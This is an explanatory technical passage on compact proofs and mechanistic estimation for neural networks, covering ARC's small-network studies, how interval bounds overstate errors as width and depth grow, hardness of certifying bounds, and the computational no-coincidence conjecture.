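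A random network has no learned structure to find, so in that sense all its weights are noise. The result therefore supports the idea that the combined effect of noise can be estimated without computing it in full. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. Some of the higher-order terms that the method discards can become important in a trained network, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to keep.

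#### Very small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to estimate the accuracy of very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The researchers spent the most time on recurrent networks whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update the values of a few neurons at each step.

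| Parameters | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Much better than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, the difference between the two logits is a linear formula in each of six input regions. In four regions, the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, it compares the two numbers with weights that are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The errors come from the thin slice of inputs where this mismatch changes the answer. The size of that slice gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

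The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the first four regions, and 22 from the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection during training, so it considers the network fully understood. It draws the same conclusion about the 32-parameter network, but less confidently.

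The 432-parameter network has too many regions to go through one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers instead looked for recognisable features and found them in five of the 16 neurons. One neuron, for example, stores the largest number before the latest one. Others leave out one particular recent number and use the largest of the rest. Extending this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained network.

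The researchers still couldn't turn these findings into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and don't clearly correspond to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the researchers haven't accounted for the approximation errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

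## How the exchange between length and tightness should scale

The networks that find the largest number all have one layer and vectors of 32 numbers, while language models have dozens of layers and vectors of thousands. No study has measured how the bound of a compact proof changes with a network's width or depth, so the estimate below is a calculation that treats the leftover weights as random numbers. None of the papers on compact proofs includes this estimate, but *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves its central step for a closely related method.

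### What each unmultiplied product adds

Each entry in the product of two leftover matrices is a sum of d terms, where d is the width of the vectors. Each term is a number from one matrix times a number from the other. If all these numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of √d.

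A checker that ignores the signs adds up absolute values instead. The absolute value of a standard normal number averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. Each term is a product of two such numbers, so the checker's total is about (2/π)d. The true entry has an average absolute size of √(2/π)·√d. The checker therefore overstates it by a factor of

(2/π)d / (√(2/π)·√d) = √(2d/π) ≈ 0.80√d

Each additional matrix multiplies the true size by √d and the checker's total by 0.80d, so the overestimate grows by another factor of 0.80√d. If C leaves n products unmultiplied, it overstates the error by a factor of about (0.80√d)ⁿ.

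Mao and colleagues study interval propagation, which multiplies the widths of the neurons' ranges by the absolute values of the weights at each linear layer, much as the recursive max row-diff trick does. They compare the result with the exact range, found by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values. For two random matrices, they prove that the ratio of the propagated range to the exact one approaches √(2d/π) as the network width d grows. Putting a ReLU between the matrices lowers this ratio by a factor of √2, because about half the neurons are switched off. For deeper networks, they guarantee only one such factor for every two matrices. In untrained image networks, they measured an overestimate that grew as a power of the width and exponentially with depth.

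### Checking the estimate at width 32

The measured leftover in the QK table gives two points of comparison:

| Products left unmultiplied | Predicted overstatement | Measured overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.94 / 1.85 = 4.3 |
| 3 | 92 | 97 / 1.85 = 52 |

(The bound of 5.67 doesn't belong in this comparison, because it concerns a slightly different leftover, for which Gross and colleagues don't give the true value.)

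The prediction for three products is too high by a factor of 1.8. Given the actual sizes of the four remainder matrices, the model predicts a recursive bound of about 94, close to the real 97, so the error is in the predicted size of the true leftover. Part of the error arises because the measured figures are for the worst of 64 rows, and the true leftover varies more from row to row than the bound does. When Gross and colleagues used random matrices, the worst row averaged 1.31, which would make the bound overstate the true leftover by a factor of about 72. The rest of the error comes from the weak pattern in the trained weights, which raises the true leftover to 1.85.

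The model is therefore accurate to within a factor of two on this network. We can't confirm from two numbers at a single width that the overstatement grows with √d, so we rely on Mao and colleagues' theorem and their measurements on untrained networks for that.

### Wider and deeper networks

At a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, 0.80√d is about 51:

| Products left unmultiplied | Width 32 | Width 4,096 |
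|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 51 |
| 3 | 92 | 130,000 |
| 6 | 8,500 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 12 | 7 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Whether overstating the leftover makes a proof fail depends on how much larger the understood pattern is than the leftover. In the small network, the entries of the QK table rise by about 440 from the smallest token to the largest, which is roughly 240 times the true leftover, so C can overstate the leftover by a factor of 52 and still prove an accuracy of about 30%. With the same ratio at width 4,096, a proof could still work with one product left unmultiplied, but not with three.

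*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth even in linear networks whose layers preserve all distances. For example, if an upright square centred on the origin is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains the result is √2 times as wide. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but a method that draws a new upright square after each rotation ends with one 16 times too wide.

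### A staircase of proofs

C can remove one factor of 0.80√d by multiplying out one more product. The QK leftover is a product of four matrices, so this gives four levels of length and tightness. The table assumes a vocabulary v of 64 at width 32 and 50,000 at width 4,096, and counts multiplications by the schoolbook method.

| What C multiplies out | Growth of cost | Overstatement, width 32 | Multiplications, width 4,096 | Overstatement, width 4,096 |
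|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | vd + d² | 92 | 4 × 10⁸ | 130,000 |
| Q and K | vd + d³ | 20 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 2,600 |
| E, Q and K | vd² | 4.5 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 51 |
| All four | v²d | 1 | 10¹³ | 1 |

Going from the top row to the third takes about 2,000 times as many operations and reduces the overstatement by a factor of 2,600. The last step multiplies the operations by another 12 and reduces the overstatement by another factor of 51. On this estimate, multiplying out reduces the overstatement by a larger factor than it increases the computation, and the final step gives the most improvement for the computation it adds. A modern graphics processor can do 10¹³ multiplications in seconds.

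Proved accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to computation. In the small network, more than nine tenths of the gain came before the last step. Most of the gain comes when the error bound falls to about the size of the difference between one token and the next. Before that, extra computation can improve proved accuracy very little. At width 4,096, a proof might reduce its overstatement from 130,000 to 2,600 and still have a vacuous bound.

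#### When a nonlinear layer blocks the stairs

A ReLU between two matrices blocks this staircase, because C can't merge them into one table.

A proof can still bound each matrix by its largest singular value. A random d-by-d matrix typically stretches a vector by a factor of √d and stretches no vector by much more than 2√d, so this bound overstates the matrix's typical effect by a factor of 2 at any width. A ReLU blocks about half the neurons, which shrinks a typical small error by a factor of √2 but doesn't change the worst case. The overstatement is therefore about 2.8 per layer, or about 260,000 over 12 layers. Interval propagation through the same layers at width 4,096 would overstate the error by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸.

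Computing singular values takes on the order of d³ operations per matrix, about as many as a matrix product. This saves no computation where C can multiply, but it keeps the width out of the estimate where C can't. The estimate still grows with depth, as in the layer-by-layer proofs for small language models. A deeper network needs either a smaller leftover in every layer or an argument that errors don't pass freely from one layer to the next.

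### Where the estimate could fail

The calculation predicts how much C overstates the leftover, but not how big the leftover is. Wider networks might follow their main pattern more closely, which would make the leftover smaller and a large overstatement less important. Nobody has measured whether they do.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. If the leftovers in neighbouring matrices line up, their product is larger than the model predicts. The proof then overstates the noise's effect by less, but only because the actual effect is greater. If training has made the leftovers cancel, the proof overstates the effect by more than predicted, though there may also be a pattern that a better proof could use. This seems to happen in the modular addition networks.

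The total also depends on the width of the attention head, which Gross and colleagues set equal to the width of the rest of the network. In language models, a head often works with vectors of only about 128 numbers. At that width, the sum between Q and K would contribute a factor of 9 instead of 51, and the total for three products would fall from 130,000 to about 23,000.

Attention also behaves differently from a stack of matrices because a deep transformer multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both contain errors. The model doesn't cover products of two uncertain quantities.

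#### Networks trained for tight bounds

A developer can also change the weights. Mao and colleagues prove that, for two linear layers, interval propagation is exact only if all the terms in each sum have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. Under this condition, if no weight is zero, one can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² entries in the product, or 63 of 1,024 at width 32.

Training can still push networks close to this condition. The table covers a four-layer network that classifies small photographs, where an adversary may change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. The overstatement is the ratio of the interval bound to the best possible bound for very small changes to the image. The certified share is the percentage of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a more precise verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer.

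| Training method | Accuracy | Overstatement | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only (PGD) | 81.2% | 1,000 | |
| Weak penalty on interval bounds (IBP-R) | 78.2% | 30 | 62.0% |
| Interval bounds on part of the region (SABR) | 75.6% | 5.5 | 57.7% |
| Interval bounds on the whole region (IBP) | 63.0% | 1.2 | 51.3% |

Nearly eliminating the overstatement lowered accuracy by 18 points. The highest certified share came from a network whose interval bounds were still 30 times too wide, because a more precise verifier could make up the difference. This suggests that fine-tuning a network to reduce its noise could help compact proofs well before the noise is gone. These networks are image classifiers and the guarantees cover small regions around single images, so the loss of accuracy for a language model could be quite different.

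### The cost of reading the weights

The number of weights sets a lower limit on a proof's length. If C never reads some weight, its bound must remain valid even if that weight is enormous, and one enormous weight can make the network answer a large share of inputs wrongly.

The four-number network has 8,320 weights. The sub-cubic proofs take about two million operations, or 250 per weight, which is well above this minimum.

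For a large model, the floor is very low. Running a language model on one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a proof whose length is linear in the number of weights would take about as much computation as running the model on a few tokens. Even a modest random test takes tens of thousands of inputs. It would be remarkable if a proof could generally guarantee a model's behaviour on all inputs with less computation than such a test, and the staircase suggests that the guarantee would usually be vacuous.

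A proof's length does not measure the human effort needed to write it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the difficulty of writing proofs by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models.

#### A shortcut with random checks

A known method can achieve some of the tightness of longer proofs with close to the computation of the shortest. Only checking counts toward proof length, so someone could multiply two matrices A and B in advance and give C the product as a table T. C then only has to confirm that T = AB. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found that C can do this by choosing a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Tr. The test needs three matrix-vector products, so the number of operations is proportional to the number of matrix entries. A wrong table fails the test at least half the time, and its chance of passing 40 independent repetitions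 is less than one in a trillion.

At width 4,096, C could use this test to confirm the product of E, Q and K with roughly 40 to 100 times the compute needed to read the weights, instead of 2,000 times. At width 32 the test saves nothing, since 40 repetitions take more compute than the multiplication.

The result would not strictly be a proof, and rounding errors would complicate the comparison. But the small remaining risk is only that the arithmetic is wrong, and the bound would still cover every input. The test wouldn't help with nonlinear layers, which have no single table to check.

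### Why certifying can be harder than knowing

Research on random matrices gives some reason to doubt that a cleverer inequality could capture most of the cancellation with little computation. The clearest example comes from *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019).

Take a symmetric n-by-n table W of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n (2/n on the diagonal). Choose a sign, plus or minus, for each of the n positions. Add up all the entries of the table, but flip an entry's sign if its row and column have opposite signs, and divide the total by n. How large can one make the result by choosing the signs well? In symbols, the task is to maximise

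xᵀWx, where every entry of x is 1/√n or −1/√n

Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, too many to try when n is large, but the true maximum is known to approach about 1.526 as n grows.

Bandeira and colleagues distinguish optimisation, which means finding signs that give a high value, from certification, which means computing an upper bound on the maximum that is guaranteed to hold for every possible table. A compact proof requires the same kind of guarantee, because C's bound must be valid for all weights.

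| | Value for large n |
|---|---|
| Signs read off the direction that W stretches most | 1.273 |
| True maximum | 1.526 |
| Certificate from the largest eigenvalue of W | 2 |

Optimisation is easy here. An algorithm by Montanari gets as close to 1.526 as one likes in a reasonable time, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. The simplest certificate is the largest eigenvalue, which for a symmetric matrix is the highest value of xᵀWx over all vectors of length 1, whatever their entries. It is about 2. Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can certify anything lower, even 1.99. ("Efficient" means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

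#### The argument from disguised matrices

The argument uses matrices that look random but aren't. A random matrix W is rotated so that the directions it stretches most include a hidden vector whose entries all have the same magnitude. The rotation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but raises the maximum over such vectors from 1.526 to nearly 2.

An algorithm that could certify a bound of 1.99 for ordinary random tables could not do so for the disguised ones, because the bound is false for them, so its output would distinguish the two kinds of table. If no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, none can certify 1.99 for ordinary random tables.

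Bandeira and colleagues prove this link between the two problems. They also prove that a large family of tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data cannot solve the underlying detection problem. Extending this result to all efficient tests requires assuming that low-degree polynomials do as well as any efficient method. Researchers believe this for a large class of problems but have not proved it.

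Worst-case bounding is hard to avoid because an ordinary-looking table might contain a hidden arrangement that makes all its entries push the result in the same direction. Unlike an estimate, a certificate has to rule this out.

Another of their examples has a more striking gap. A random logic puzzle contains m conditions on n true-or-false variables, and a random guess satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. When m is much larger than n, no assignment satisfies noticeably more than 7/8 of the conditions. But earlier results suggest that an efficient method can't even certify that at least one condition must fail unless m is much larger than n^1.5. Those results cover a powerful family of methods called sum-of-squares, and the claim that they extend to all efficient methods is again a conjecture.

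#### How far this applies to leftover weights

These results don't show that the bound of 97 on the QK leftover is the best possible. The QK leftover has only 64² entries, so C can compute its exact maximum efficiently by multiplying everything out. Whether C can get a good bound in the time it takes to read the weights is still open, and Bandeira and colleagues' result doesn't address such fine distinctions between efficient methods.

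The loss in their main example is also mild. A certificate of 2 overstates the true maximum by 31%, and the percentage doesn't get worse as n grows. A proof that overstated each leftover by only 31% would be excellent.

The comparison fits deep networks with long inputs better. In these networks, the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, nonlinear layers prevent C from merging the matrices, and the worst input may be as hard to rule out as the hidden signs. But the theorem is about random matrices, and trained weights may have structure that makes a certificate easier to find or makes the worst case occur.

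### The no-coincidence conjecture

A more optimistic idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits without sending two inputs to the same output. A circuit is special if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.

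This would be an extraordinary accident in a circuit without structure. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of leading to an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so we would expect about a thousand hits. The probability of no hits is e⁻¹⁰²⁴. However, some circuits have no hits for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones.

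The conjecture says that there is an efficient program V, which reads a circuit together with a piece of advice and then accepts or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

- For every special circuit, some advice of reasonable length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. "Reasonable length" means at most polynomial in the circuit's size, though ARC suspects that advice only slightly longer than the circuit's description would be enough.

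ARC arrived at this version after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But a program could recognise those fairly well by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation, and many random circuits also give the same output on every input. The property in the final version is hard to test by sampling because finding one hit could take about 2ⁿ attempts.

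#### What it would and wouldn't imply

If the conjecture is true, surprising behaviour in a circuit always has an explanation that a program can check efficiently. ARC hopes the same holds for neural networks. A trained network's low loss is very surprising compared with a random network's, so its weights should contain a reason for it.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, though, because V may accept some circuits that aren't special, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Its chance of being special is about 1/e, or 37%, so it wouldn't be much of a coincidence if it were. V has to accept every special circuit of this type and may be unable to distinguish them from the others, so ARC expects it to accept some that aren't special. If the second condition required V to reject all circuits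 that aren't special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

So even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee that compact proofs exist. It also treats residual noise differently. If leftover weights behave like random numbers, we expect them to cancel, so their cancellation needs no special explanation. An explanation in ARC's sense could assume it and concentrate on why the network is accurate, whereas a compact proof would still have to show that these particular weights cancel.

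The conjecture is unproved, and ARC thinks that even if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is special purely by chance. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms of itself.

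Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose moving the question from circuits to neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise a striking pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence. They prove that wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU is never negative, so it has to be shifted down by the right amount to meet it.

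These are still untrained networks. ARC's more recent account of its plans, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, centres on the matching sampling principle instead.

### Networks that correct their own errors

The estimates for deep networks assume that each layer passes on the errors it receives. A network could instead remove them as it goes. Suppose a neuron's value should be 0 or 1 but arrives with an error of up to 0.25. Two ReLUs can clean it up:

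ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This function gives exactly 0 for any x up to 0.25 and 1 for any x of 0.75 or above. A proof that uses only the most the function can stretch a distance has to double the error at each layer. If it also uses the fact that x is always near 0 or 1, it can reset the error to zero at each layer, so the error bound is no worse after a hundred layers than after one.

Gross and colleagues cite work on error correction of this general kind by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), whose *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies networks that represent more features than they have neurons. The features' directions have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up small errors from the others. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer with random weights in which the errors in each sum have independent random signs and mostly cancel. When an input has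 s active features, and s is less than the cube root of the width d, a feature's signal is about √(d/s) and the error is about 1, apart from logarithmic factors.

The guarantee holds with high probability over the random choice of weights, so almost all networks built this way work, but it doesn't certify any particular one. To do that, a checker would have to examine how the directions in that network overlap. This takes a lot of computation, even though the reason errors can stay small through many layers is easy to state.

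More systematic designs can avoid this problem. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) reports that accumulating errors had limited an earlier construction to a single layer, and presents one that eliminates the error and works at any depth. Even a very deep network designed this way might have a short proof. These constructions are theoretical, and nobody has shown that training produces anything similar in a language model.

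Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to find out when trained networks have a comparable property. They borrow from renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. At each step, physicists average over the finest details and work out how the remaining quantities interact. As the scale gets coarser, some details matter more and others, which physicists call irrelevant, fade away.

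If leftover weights were irrelevant in this sense, their influence would shrink from one level of description to the next, and a proof could discard them with a small, fixed allowance for error. Greenspan and colleagues hope for such guarantees, or at least for diagnostics that indicate when fine detail is safe to ignore. But a network has no obvious counterpart to physical distance, so they must first work out which notion of scale to use. Their candidates include the length of the text and the size of the main directions of variation in the activations. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't yet offer such a guarantee for a trained network.
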